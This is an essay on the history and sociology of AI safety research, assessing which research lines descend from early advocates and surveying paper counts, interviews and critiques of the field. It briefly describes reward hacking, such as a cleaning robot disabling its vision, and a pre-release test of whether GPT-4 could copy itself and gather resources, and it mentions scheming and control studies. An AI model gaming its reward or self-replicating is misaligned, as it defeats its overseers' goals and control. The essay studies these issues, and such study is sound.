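The early advocates founded or funded many of the organisations that now work on AI safety. But their researchers may still work mainly on problems that engineers would have tackled anyway, so the influence of the early work has to be judged separately for each line of research.

### A test for descent

Four questions help determine whether a line of research comes from the early work: Do its founding papers cite the advocates as a reason for doing it? Did people from the advocates' circle write those papers? Did the advocates' funders pay for it? Would somebody else have done the work at about the same time anyway?

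Whether a research topic comes from the early work depends mostly on whether researchers would have pursued it anyway. Nobody can observe that, but there are clues. If outsiders were already publishing on the subject, or a company or an army had its own reason to fund it, the work would probably have appeared before long. Citations are weak evidence, because an author can mention Bostrom in the introduction and take every method from elsewhere. Funding is little better, since Open Philanthropy supported so many projects after 2016 that almost any topic has some link to it.

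On this test, a topic's descent from the early work is strong if its people, citations or funding can be traced to the early advocates and nobody else seemed about to do the work. Descent is moderate if that link exists but outsiders had already worked out much of the method, and weak if an independent literature was already growing.

### Agent foundations

On 23 December 2014, MIRI released the research programme that people in the field now call agent foundations. Its original title was "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests" (MIRI, *Our new technical research agenda overview*, 2014). Nobody knew how anyone would build a superintelligence, so MIRI looked for theory that would hold for any design.

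Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* gave the most space to "highly reliable agent designs", under four headings. One is how an agent should model a world that includes itself, since standard theory puts the agent outside its environment. Another is decision theory, and in particular what makes a decision good when, for example, other agents can predict it. The third is logical uncertainty, which concerns statements that a reasoner could settle with enough computing time but has not, such as whether the trillionth digit of pi is a 7. Ordinary probability theory doesn't cover this uncertainty, because it assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of what it knows. The last is Vingean reflection, named after the writer Vernor Vinge, which concerns how an agent can have good reason to trust a successor more intelligent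 than itself when it cannot predict what the successor will do. The same problem arises at each step of the process Good described, in which machines design better machines.

Two shorter parts dealt with error tolerance, which includes the off-switch problem, and with value specification, the problem of stating what people want.

Agent foundations certainly comes from the early work, because the early advocates wrote the programme themselves, but little of it survives. In 2016 MIRI added a second agenda, in which Taylor and colleagues (2016) set out eight research areas for advanced machine learning systems. They focused on error tolerance and value specification, and noted that many of the areas already interested the wider machine learning community. MIRI ended its technical research in 2024 and turned to advocacy. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) sorted the safety papers at ten leading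 conferences from 2020 to 2025 by topic, and agent foundations accounted for 37 of 2,182, or 1.7%.

Much of this work appears on internet forums, so conference papers understate it. It has still declined, most likely because deep learning produced capable systems without needing a theory of agents. Researchers could experiment on these systems, and the theory explained little about them. Most of the theory's questions remain unsolved, though nobody has shown that they were confused.

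### Concrete Problems in AI Safety

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), written by six researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, is about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. It uses an imaginary office-cleaning robot to illustrate five problems.

| Problem | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The objective leaves out things that people care about | The robot knocks over a vase because that route is quicker |
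| Reward hacking | The system scores well in a way its designers did not want | Rewarded for seeing no mess, the robot disables its own vision |
| Scalable oversight | People cannot afford to check every action | The robot must bin sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but can't ask about each object |
| Safe exploration | Learning by trial and error includes disastrous trials | While experimenting with ways to mop, the robot puts a wet mop in an electrical socket |
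| Distributional shift | Conditions differ from those in training | The robot has never met an office pet and tries to wash it with soap |

The problems are harder than the examples suggest. Penalising the robot for any change to its surroundings would discourage side effects, but it would also give the robot a reason to stop other people from changing anything. Designers could instead penalise the robot's influence over its environment, using a measure from information theory called empowerment. But empowerment measures how precisely an agent can control its surroundings, rather than how large its effects are, so a button that cuts the power to a million homes scores only one bit.

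In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", Amodei and colleagues credited Bostrom, the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI with raising the long-term concern, and described MIRI as working "at a more philosophical level". Informal writing on safety by two of the paper's six authors inspired parts of it. The paper also had clear personal ties to the early work, since Christiano was a co-author and Amodei was advising Open Philanthropy.

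The five problems don't all have the same origin. Amodei and colleagues found a sizable body of earlier work on safe exploration and distributional shift, but less on side effects and reward hacking. Those two are close to the early arguments. Wiener's bottle factory is an example of a side effect, and Omohundro's chess robot, which inflates its register of games won, is an example of reward hacking. Even without the early warnings, engineers would no doubt have kept running into such failures and named them. The warnings added the idea that these failures belong together and get more serious as systems become more capable.

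### Learning from human feedback

If nobody can write down a good objective, a machine might learn one from people's judgments. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues had people compare pairs of one- to two-second video clips and pick the one in which a simulated robot or game player did better. A neural network, the reward predictor, learned to assign rewards that fitted those choices. A second network learned to act in ways that maximized the predicted reward, and its new attempts supplied more clips.

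The predictor uses a formula much like the one behind chess ratings. If R(A) and R(B) are the total predicted rewards of two clips, the chance that a person prefers A is

exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))).

If two clips have predicted rewards of 2 and 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 73%. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because they make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious. This lowers the chance to 71%. Training then adjusts the predicted rewards so that the predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

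The method needed surprisingly little human effort. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which nobody knew how to write a reward by hand. Collecting feedback throughout training also kept the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the reward it had learned, a form of reward hacking.

The citations and people involved suggest a strong link to the early work. In their 2017 paper, Christiano and colleagues gave misalignment as a motive and cited Bostrom, Russell and *Concrete Problems*. Amodei and DeepMind's Shane Legg were co-authors. The method, however, came from other research. Its basic approach follows work by Riad Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014, and its way of asking for preferences comes from a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson and others. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone were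 already training agents on real human feedback in 2009. These earlier projects used much simpler tasks, and the 2017 paper's new contribution was to make the idea work with deep learning.

In inverse reinforcement learning, an older related method, a machine infers a goal by watching someone pursue it. Russell and Andrew Ng published the standard algorithms in 2000.

The same small group of researchers extended training with human feedback from backflips to chatbots. *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (2023) cites the steps in between, which were 2018 work on Atari games by Leike, Legg, Amodei and others, and the 2020 paper "Learning to summarize with human feedback", whose authors include Amodei and Christiano. OpenAI used the technique to make its language models follow instructions, and then in ChatGPT.

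The early work had a moderate influence on the technique that made models more obedient. The advocates' circle developed it, but outsiders already had most of the ideas it needed, and any company selling a chatbot would have wanted one that followed instructions. Without the advocates, somebody else would probably have developed it within a few years. It is also an awkward success for them to claim, because it made models much easier to sell.

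### Supervising work that people cannot check

Human feedback works only if the person giving it can tell which result is better. This is easy for a backflip and much harder for 10,000 lines of code. Scalable oversight covers methods for supervising work that is hard to judge.

The term "scalable oversight" comes from *Concrete Problems*, and the main early proposals came from some of the same people. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei suggested having two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, in the hope that people can recognise a flaw once it is pointed out. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), by Jan Leike, David Krueger, Legg and others, proposed training AI assistants with human feedback and then using them to help people judge harder work.

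This line of experimental research has as strong a claim as any other to have come from the early concern about advanced AI. The problem barely existed in 2018, when people could still check nearly everything an AI system produced, so there was little commercial reason to study it. Companies have that reason now, and without the early advocates they would presumably have started studying the problem when their customers began to complain. Silva counts 113 papers on the subject, about 5% of all the safety papers counted.

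### Interpretability and robustness

Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model, is the largest topic in Silva's count, at 761 papers, or 35%. It has an obvious use against Bostrom's treacherous turn, since looking inside a model may reveal what behavioural tests miss.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei and colleagues listed interpretability, which they called "transparency", with privacy and fairness among related subjects that other researchers were already studying, not among their five problems. Chris Olah, one of the paper's lead authors, later headed interpretability research at Anthropic, and the circle of AI safety advocates has favoured reverse engineering, in which researchers try to identify the mechanism behind a particular behaviour. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) point out in *AI Safety for Everyone* that interpretability methods have existed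 since the rise of deep learning, often under the name of explainable AI. Doctors and banks wanted explanations from their software for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. Descent from the early work is therefore weak for interpretability as a whole and moderate for reverse engineering.

The advocates had even less influence on robustness research. Making systems work reliably with noisy data is ordinary engineering. Research on adversarial attacks, such as tiny changes to an image that make a program misread it, grew out of machine learning and computer security. Lin and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that found AI safety and AI security had developed somewhat separately. Red-teaming, in which people try to provoke a system into misbehaving, comes from the military and computer security, and accounts for another 19% of the safety papers. So more than half of the published safety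 papers are on topics that would very likely have had a large literature without the advocates.

### Tests for dangerous capabilities

A capability test checks whether a model could do serious harm if it, or its user, tried. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a team at Christiano's Alignment Research Center tested whether the model could copy itself to new machines and gather resources, two behaviours Omohundro had predicted. The team concluded that the model was not capable of them, and later became an independent organisation called METR.

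It is hard to see who else would have devised that test in 2023. Tests for help with biological weapons or hacking depend less on the early work, because governments have worried about both for decades and employ people to work on them. The link to the early work is therefore strong for tests of loss of control but only moderate for tests of misuse.

Few academic papers cover such tests. In six years of conferences, Silva found 11 papers on dangerous-capability evaluations, 14 on scheming and deception, two on control (methods for using a model safely even if it is working against its developers), and one on biological risk. She remarks that the field's peer-reviewed work hardly covers the catastrophic risks on which it bases its public case. This is true of the conferences, but her count leaves out the company documents and institute reports in which testers publish most of their results.

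### Company frameworks and computing thresholds

Developers need to act on the results of safety tests. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied safeguards to test results. If a model showed a certain dangerous capability, the company would pause until it had specified protections in place. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within a year. METR helped develop the idea, and Karnofsky promoted it as "if-then commitments".

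The contents of these frameworks also suggest where they came from. Silva notes that they converge on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most, with the exception of Nvidia's and Cohere's, have no trigger for discrimination, which researchers have documented far more thoroughly. The early advocates' priorities explain this focus well. Another reason may be that companies find it easier to promise action on dangers their models don't yet pose than on harms they already cause.

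Anthropic's policy draws strongly on the early work, but its commitment to pausing has weakened. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and no longer promised to pause development when it lacked a significant lead over competitors. Its founders distrusted the AI race, but its main precaution now depended on its position in that race.

Rules based on computing power have more mixed origins. A company can estimate in advance how many arithmetic operations it will need to train a model, so lawmakers can impose duties on models above a threshold. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. California's 2025 law on frontier models uses a threshold of 10^26, as did a 2023 US executive order that has since been revoked.

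The early warnings had at most a moderate influence on the use of training-compute thresholds in AI regulation. Good, Omohundro and Bostrom reasoned about goals and said little about the cost of training, so the connection is through people rather than through their arguments. In 2018 Amodei and a colleague at OpenAI publicised how fast the computing used in the largest training runs was growing, and researchers at a governance centre that began inside the Future of Humanity Institute later argued for regulating computing power. But the United States had already restricted exports of powerful computers by their speed in the 1990s, and officials who wanted to single out the biggest models needed something they could measure.

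| Line of work | Early source | Strength of descent | Present state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | MIRI's 2014 agenda | Strong | Marginal: 37 of 2,182 safety papers |
| Human feedback | Christiano and colleagues, 2017, with forerunners from 2009 | Moderate | A standard part of training chatbots |
| Scalable oversight | *Concrete Problems*, 2016 | Strong | Active but small: 113 papers |
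| Interpretability | None of its own; Olah links it to the 2016 paper | Weak overall, moderate for reverse engineering | The largest topic: 761 papers |
| Robustness and red-teaming | Mostly machine learning and computer security | Weak | Large: 549 papers |
| Capability tests | Omohundro's and Bostrom's predictions | Strong for loss of control, moderate for misuse | In use at companies and state institutes; 11 conference papers |
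| Company frameworks | METR and Anthropic, 2023 | Strong | Widespread; Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in 2026 |
| Computing thresholds | OpenAI and Oxford researchers, from 2018 | Moderate at most | Law in the European Union and California |

The early work's influence is generally most visible in the study of problems that would arise only with very capable systems, and in the rules companies set for themselves. It is least visible in the topics most common at conferences.

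### Counting papers

Historians of the field disagree about where it came from, and the counts can't resolve the disagreement because each depends on how it defines the field. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) trace the field to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and say *Concrete Problems* then turned their concerns into a technical agenda. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh see AI safety as a natural extension of the safety engineering that produced reliable aircraft and medicines. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) allow for both origins, tracing the field's distant roots to safety engineering and its founding to the arguments about existential risk.

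Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research on 1 November 2023 for papers that combined AI terms with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers by following references from 11 influential works, including one by Ng and Russell from 2000. After reading, they kept 383 of nearly 2,800 papers. Of eight types of risk, noise and outliers in data was the most common, and undesirable behaviour, which includes the few papers on existential risk, was the least common.

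Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh take their review's findings as a challenge to the idea that AI safety is mainly about existential risk. The findings do challenge that idea for the peer-reviewed literature. But a search for "robust" finds many papers on noisy data by researchers who may never have thought of themselves as working on AI safety. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that the review also leaves out online forums and most company research, where the advocates' successors do much of their publishing.

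Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship among safety and ethics researchers. They used keyword lists and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classed 2,874 as purely safety, 2,959 as purely ethics and 609 as mixed. Among authors with at least two papers, 83% of collaborations were within safety or within ethics.

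Safety research therefore has its own social world. That would be expected if it grew from a distinct community, but fields with different methods also separate without distinct founders. The headline figure overstates the separation, since 51% of the authors in the network were mixed by the same classification. Roytburg and Miller also stress that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the camps, but the figure was still 53% when they shuffled the labels at random. Most of that concentration comes from a few very prolific authors and has little to do with safety or ethics.

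Co-authorship doesn't show whose ideas a paper uses. A researcher could take her whole agenda from Bostrom without ever writing a paper with anyone who had met him. Roytburg and Miller left out citations because people cite work for many reasons, and their analysis starts in 2020, after most of the lines of research described here had begun.

Silva's count is the newest and the best for measuring growth. It covers 69,290 papers, which two language models classified from their titles and abstracts. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), when they overtook ethics papers. The steepest proportional rise came between 2023 and 2024, from 160 papers to 580, just after the release of ChatGPT and a decade after *Superintelligence*.

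Her definition is narrower than Roytburg and Miller's, which includes robustness and explainability, so the two totals are not comparable. The labels are also somewhat uncertain. When a different model repeated the step that decides whether safety or ethics is central to a paper, its labels matched the original ones 85% of the time, but much of that agreement could have come by chance. An error of that size would not undo a 38-fold increase, but it could easily matter for a topic with 11 papers.

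### Counting people

Stephen McAleese estimated in September 2025 that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, up from about 400 in 2022. He searched for organisations with the help of an AI research tool, visited their websites and estimated how many staff at each worked on safety. His estimates came to 620 people at 68 active technical organisations and 489 at 45 non-technical ones, which work in areas such as policy and advocacy.

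The staff figures fill some of the gaps in the publication counts. METR, the British government's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, three organisations McAleese lists under testing, had about 100 technical staff between them, though the subject had only 11 conference papers. Agent foundations looks small by both measures, with three groups and eight people in total, or 1.3% of the technical staff.

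The total is rough. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI estimated that it had about 18 technical safety staff, while McAleese had counted ten. Someone at a Cambridge centre, listed with 25 people, thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. The count also largely missed Chinese institutes and academics who work on safety outside organisations that use the name. The Berkeley researcher suggested calling it a count of people at AI safety organisations, which is more accurate.

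Even a perfect headcount would give equal weight to someone who joined in 2012 after reading LessWrong and someone who joined in 2024 for the good pay and interesting models. Without the early advocates, the first might never have entered the field, while the second might still have been doing much the same job under another title.

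## What interviews and field studies show about the community's culture

A few researchers have read AI safety forums and questioned people who work in the field to learn what newcomers read, whom they trust, and what they accept as a good argument. Papers and staff lists don't show these things. The researchers chose cases that looked informative rather than sampling at random, so their studies can show that a habit exists and how it works, but not how common it is.

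### Forums, forecasts, papers and prizes

The best-known field study appeared in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. Shazeda Ahmed wrote it with Klaudia Jaźwińska, Amy Winecoff, Archana Ahlawat and Mona Wang, her colleagues at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. In an interview with two philosophers on Overthink (*Episode 101*), Ahmed said the research began in 2022 with the FTX Future Fund, the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried's grant-making body. The fund closed after his exchange went bankrupt that year, but the community it had funded continued.

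Ahmed and colleagues concluded that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in decisions today) had merged into one "epistemic community". Political scientists use the term for networks of experts who influence policy. The standard definition, which *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) applies to AI researchers, requires "recognised expertise". Ahmed's team require only that members share values and methods of producing knowledge, including standards of proof. Yudkowsky's circle in 2005 would meet their definition, but hardly the standard one, since few outsiders regarded its members as experts.

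The team studied the community at four "sites". In Ahmed's view, the same activities recruit people and produce the community's knowledge, according to a UC Santa Cruz announcement of her talk (2025). This is easiest to see online, where members give career advice and post research on forums without peer review. Others quickly build on these posts because they think the problem is urgent. Newcomers read many of the same books, including *Superintelligence*, William MacAskill's work on effective altruism and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. Many come from computer science, engineering, mathematics or physics, and some from philosophy.

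Another of the sites is AI forecasting, which supplies the dates and probabilities that make the work seem urgent. Ahmed notes that the community also has its own polling organisations, whose figures reach journalists and policymakers. When she studied the research papers, she was interested in how anyone can produce knowledge about something so speculative. For a separate study, her team asked alignment researchers what they do every day and how they know they are making progress.

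Prize competitions pay people outside the community to work on its questions. In 2022, the Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its probability estimates about AI. Ahmed also points to a pool of about $20 million at the US National Science Foundation, which funds work on the community's questions in ordinary university departments.

Because Bankman-Fried was an effective altruist, a study that begins with his fund will find many people who share effective altruist ideas and miss someone who works on adversarial attacks with a defence grant. Ahmed is also openly critical. She told Overthink that the release of ChatGPT was a marketing stunt and that institutions "quickly fell for this hype". *First Monday* published her study in a special issue on AI and power. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes the issue's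 editors' complaint that a few industrialists constrain what computer scientists can publish. But much of her description doesn't depend on her opinions, because people inside the field describe the same habits.

### Seventeen insiders on the field's mistakes

*Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024), published by the safety research organisation FAR.AI, reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts held between March 2023 and February 2024. Among other things, McLean asked them whether the community had made any big mistakes.

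| Mistake | People who raised it |
|---|---|
| Relying too much on abstract theory | 9 |
| Being too insular | 8 |
| Communicating badly with the public | 6 |
| Helping to create the leading AI companies | 5 |
| Deferring to a few leaders | 4 |
| Calling for a pause in AI development | 3 |
| Neglecting policy and public opinion | 3 |

People who complained about theory mainly meant Yudkowsky's essays and Bostrom's book. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, objected to long arguments from loose analogies that nobody had tried to test. Evan Hubinger defended MIRI's theoretical work, arguing that MIRI did most of it before there were capable general-purpose models to experiment on. He agreed that the best work now is empirical. His defence explains why the early researchers chose theory, but it doesn't show that the theory was useful.

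The interviewees disagreed about how the field communicates. Four thought some advocates were too extreme or strange, while David Krueger thought the field was too afraid to say plainly that AI might take over. Daniel Filan compared the founding of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind to people worried about climate change starting the three biggest oil companies.

McLean warns that his counts are minimums, because he did not raise every topic with everyone. They are also poor estimates of opinion. Even in a random sample, nine of 17 people agreeing would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 31% to 74%. His sample wasn't random, since he looked for seniority and a range of backgrounds and opinions among people he could easily reach.

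Small samples are much better at revealing which opinions exist than how common they are. If a fifth of the field held some view, 17 people drawn at random would include at least one of them 98% of the time. But this reasoning fails for people the interviewer can't reach. Nobody from MIRI was available, which is a serious gap because many of the 17 criticised MIRI. The interviews do show that several senior people who take the danger seriously also think the movement has made major errors. Adam Gleave, who founded FAR.AI, told McLean that the community's record "quite possibly has been harmful for the world".

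### Old habits

Several of these complaints concern habits that made sense when the field was tiny. The early advocates published on forums because journals had little interest in their work. Researchers still use LessWrong and a more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, people who want to join the Alignment Forum must earn the trust of existing members, even if they work on alignment professionally. Krueger wrote in 2023 that researchers outside universities tended to give him three reasons for avoiding the usual machine learning venues: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write such papers, and were too busy.

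The habit of reasoning in probabilities also goes back to LessWrong, where Yudkowsky taught probability theory before he argued about AI. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) describes forecasting as a common feature of AI safety research. But only six of the 2,182 safety papers in Silva's count are mainly about strategy and forecasting, so most of this work evidently happens outside the leading conferences. Stating a number lets other people see what a conclusion depends on. When Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10%, a critic could replace it with 1% and redo the calculation. But readers may mistake the number for a measurement. Filan told McLean that human-level AI might arrive within ten years, but that putting numbers on it would add little information.

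Money still comes from a few sources. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, lists four grantmakers: Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Cooperative AI Foundation, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (whose main donor is Jaan Tallinn) and the British government's AI Security Institute. Transformer, which discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, reports that Coefficient has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on transformative AI. US federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment research, so an organisation that disagrees with the big donors about what matters has few other places to apply.

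Funders' preferences can also shape research. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, blames the popularity of one kind of interpretability research on the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. But the work has many supporters besides critics like Hendrycks, and it may be popular because it is promising. If the field had more funders, it would be easier to tell whether the work is popular on its merits or because funders favor it.

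The preference for technical problems has weakened in one respect. McLean's interviewees recalled that for years most of the community thought policy was a dead end and hoped to solve the problem themselves. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause, suspected that people had wanted the solution to be work they already enjoyed. By 2025, 44% of the staff in McAleese's count worked at non-technical organisations.

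The preference remains strong in research. Only 1.1% of the safety papers Silva counted used studies of people, compared with 10.5% of ethics papers. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, argues that this leaves out the system around a model, including its operators and managers. His field, system safety, has dealt with software in dangerous settings for decades and treats safety as a property of that whole system. The same model could be safe in an office where a trained person checks its output and dangerous in one where nobody does, so testing the model alone could not show whether it is safe. Dobbe acknowledges that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* recognises the need for this approach, but complains that it is missing from the summary most policymakers will read.

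### How safety and ethics came apart

Unlike AI safety, AI ethics began with studies that measured harm from systems already in use or on sale. In 2018, for example, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial face-analysis programs made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. A 2019 study found that an algorithm used in American health care referred too few Black patients for extra help. AI ethics researchers had their own conference by 2018, but *AI Development for the Public Interest* reported that AI safety still had none in 2021.

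The boundary between AI safety and work on fairness and privacy was already visible in 2016, when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* left those two topics to other researchers. This was a reasonable way to limit one paper's scope, but it became a division between communities as the two groups acquired separate funders and venues. Co-authorship records confirm this division.

The quarrel became public in 2023. When the Future of Life Institute published a letter that March calling for a pause in AI development, Gebru and three colleagues with whom she had written a well-known paper on the risks of language models replied that the letter ignored harm AI companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers. *AI safety on whose terms?*, by Lazar and Nelson, observed that major companies were reportedly investing in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that deal with harm to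 current users. Some ethics researchers also think that talk of extinction distracts the public.

People on the safety side replied that their problem was bigger. Silva quotes Max Tegmark, who said in 2023 that once everyone is extinct, all the other issues "cease to even matter". That is true only if extinction happens. If the chance of extinction is 10%, there is a 90% chance that discrimination and surveillance will matter as much as they ever did. The case for putting extinction first depends on both its scale and how far additional work would reduce the risk, and Tegmark addressed only the scale.

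Silva finds that 11% of safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. The gap is partly a result of her rules, which don't count a mention of catastrophic risk alone, even in an abstract about preventing human extinction. Her stronger evidence is a small set of papers showing that filters for toxic language, and some alignment training, work badly for speakers of African American English. The researchers present this as an ethics problem even though methods meant to make systems safe cause the harm, and none of the safety abstracts mentions Black communities.

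Two of the eight people who told McLean that the field was insular were referring to its treatment of ethics. Gleave argued that stopping a language model from producing toxic text is a good test of alignment methods, and that both sides want independent audits. If he is right, the division comes more from history and priorities than from the technical problems.

### A definition the field does not follow

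Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) take a philosophical approach to the division in *What Is AI Safety?* They start from the Safety Conception, which defines a research project as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from developing and deploying AI. This definition clearly includes research on bias and privacy. It excludes some other work on AI, such as research on whether anyone has the right to let a machine exercise power over people, because a use of power can be illegitimate without harming anyone.

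Many safety researchers would accept the Safety Conception if asked, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that practice follows two narrower ideas. One is that the field is about catastrophes from future systems. The Alignment Forum's stated main reason for existing, for instance, is that misaligned AI may pose the greatest risk civilisation has faced. The other is that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering and consists of work that uses engineering methods. This would exclude Bostrom's arguments about orthogonality and instrumental convergence, so it too is an incomplete account of the field.

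They recommend the Safety Conception for practical reasons. People who decide what counts as AI safety also influence who gets funding and whom governments consult. If researchers judged every project by the harm it might prevent, they would have no reason to treat bias as outside their field, and policymakers would hear from both groups.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's evidence about practice is weaker than their argument. It consists mostly of definitions and mission statements, and an organisation can say it exists to prevent one kind of harm without implying that AI safety covers nothing else. They also quote a series by Richard Ngo on "AGI safety" and take him to mean AI safety in general, when he could have meant only a part of it. A new definition would not settle priorities either, because a donor who thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone could accept the Safety Conception and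 still give nothing to research on bias.

### The eugenics thesis

The harshest account of the field's history, by Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, appeared in the same issue of *First Monday* as Ahmed's study. They group seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism (an optimistic Californian form of transhumanism), singularitarianism, cosmism (which looks to humanity's spread into space), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that the hope of building a superior intelligence descends from early twentieth-century eugenics, which ranked people by supposed worth and tried to breed better ones. They also argue that these movements all promise utopia and warn of apocalypse, and that this spurs believers to build AGI first.

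Some of the links between AI safety and eugenics are real. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was a leader of the British Eugenics Society. The early safety organisations had close ties to transhumanism until about 2012. *Superintelligence* discusses selecting embryos for intelligence as one route to greater-than-human minds. Ahmed described such passages to Overthink as eugenicist thought experiments.

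In 2023, James Hughes, a sociologist who runs the technology-ethics institute IEET, replied that the argument Torres was already making in public resembled a conspiracy theory and left out transhumanism's left-wing traditions. The next year, the writer Ozy Brennan objected in the magazine *Asterisk* that the acronym lumps together people who disagree about a great deal. For example, an effective altruist who buys mosquito nets may have no interest in colonising space.

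The history of the warnings is another difficulty for the thesis. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, which is critical of the field, traces the idea of machine domination to Wiener's 1960 essay. Wiener reached the idea independently of the seven movements, and Hinton and Bengio changed their minds because of the performance of working systems. The thesis therefore describes some of the institutions and their donors better than it describes the concern itself.

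Even a correct account of an idea's origins would not show that the idea is false. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson developed much of modern statistics while promoting eugenics, but correlation is still a valid method. The field's origins could matter by explaining why it overlooks some kinds of harm, which is how Silva interprets her counts. But a group that had never heard of transhumanism and cared most about the harms that could kill the most people would produce similar counts, so her counts can't be used to distinguish between the two explanations.

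### What outsiders gained, and what it costs

Working outside universities made it much easier to study alignment. Krueger told Transformer that academics regarded the subject as "very fringe" until quite recently, and the Harvard interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra compared their suspicion to what people feel towards someone trying to recruit them to a religion. A young researcher who needed publications and a supervisor's approval had good reason to choose another topic. Yudkowsky didn't need publications or a supervisor's approval, and Bostrom had his own institute.

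Universities were not completely closed to the subject. Shane Legg wrote a doctoral thesis on superintelligent machines, and Russell held a chair at Berkeley. Freedom from reviewers helps people with bad ideas as much as people with good ones. It let Yudkowsky start work on a neglected problem, but it also let him predict a singularity by 2021.

The drawbacks have grown with the field. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability reinvent existing methods because they don't engage with the usual academic venues. Transformer also quotes a group of researchers who compare studies of scheming by AI systems with the ape-language experiments of 50 years ago, in which scientists who hoped to find language read too much into what the animals did. They note that most papers claiming to find scheming were written by a small, overlapping set of people who already expected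 dangerous AI soon. That is a reason for others to repeat the experiments, though it doesn't show that the results are wrong.

Friendships and marriages create further conflicts of interest, since researchers, funders and company staff often share offices and homes in a few cities. Transformer found that people generally handled these conflicts in good faith, but outsiders have to take that on trust. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the field also has a political problem, because a technical community warned about AI before it had built a broad coalition that could turn public anger into political action.

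Insiders now defend their independence from academic publishing mainly on grounds of speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and that three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. This is a good reason to post results early, but it doesn't justify leaving them unchecked afterwards. The old excuse that nobody would publish the work no longer holds, because the leading conferences now accept safety papers in large numbers.

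### Proposals for checking the work

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a code of eight principles for the field. Its premise is that most AI researchers try to show what a system can do, while alignment researchers have to show what it will not do, even under attack. A model that behaves well 99.9% of the time would be a success in most research, but in alignment the other 0.1% might include a disaster. Navaie therefore wants independent teams to verify safety claims and researchers to state explicitly what remains uncertain. Because some findings could help attackers or reveal company secrets, he allows four levels of disclosure. The code would make claims easier to audit, but Navaie says it would not certify any system as safe.

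To see how far current practice falls short, Navaie examined ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations seriously, four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attack on its central claim. He infers that such checks can't be common, because the upper end of his confidence interval is 28%. That conclusion is too strong for ten papers that he alone coded. His method also undercounts replications, since other teams usually do them after the original paper appears. He describes the study as a pilot and plans to examine at least 30 papers with a second coder.

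A code like this also has to overcome the incentives that produced the old habits. A team that waits for outsiders to check its results will publish later than a team that doesn't. Navaie treats this as a coordination problem that journals, funders and laboratories would have to solve together. That may be easier in AI safety than elsewhere because the field has so few funders. If Coefficient Giving alone made independent checks a condition of its grants, much of the field would have to comply.

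Outsiders can already check mathematical results without anyone's cooperation. *Math for AI safety* points readers to the AI Safety Formalization Atlas, in which Mario Brčić collects proofs that a computer has verified line by line. The software tests a stranger's proof the same way as a famous researcher's, but it can't check whether the theorem's assumptions hold for any real AI system.

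## How the early predictions compare with the behaviour of real AI systems

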